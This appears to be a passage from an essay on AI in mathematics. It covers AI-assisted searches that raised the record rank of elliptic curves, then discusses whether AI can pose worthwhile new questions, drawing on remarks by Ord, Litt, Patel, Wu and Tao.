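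Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed, along with a finite number of special ones, to generate all the others. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published by Quanta Magazine in November, reports that AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

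The main obstacle here is probably the search rather than a shortage of examples. The technique is public, and a computer can confirm that the solutions on a candidate curve are independent. But suitable curves are extremely rare among a vast number of candidates, so finding one can take a great deal of computation however skilled the searcher is.

### Solving problems and posing them

All of these tests start from a question that somebody has already asked, so none of them addresses Toby Ord's objection that AI hasn't yet shown much ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point about their own benchmark, quoting Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right statement of a key lemma (an intermediate result used to prove a theorem) than to prove it.

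OpenAI's proofs weaken this objection a little, because a long proof needs lemmas and the model had to find them by itself. But it could test whether each lemma helped prove the theorem. A new field has no given theorem to work towards, and mathematicians may need decades to learn whether its questions were worth asking, so posing them is very hard to practise.

Patel replied that AI research depends less on new questions. That seems right when researchers want to improve a known measure, but it is less convincing when, as Cindy Wu pointed out, they first have to decide what to measure.

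Tao (2026) thinks that AI is using up fruitful open problems faster than people can replace them. Anyone can produce endless new problems, such as finding some distant digit of pi, but solving the vast majority of them teaches nothing. Tao compares this to a country that is short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Models that practise on open problems would face the same shortage unless they learned to identify which new problems were worth solving.
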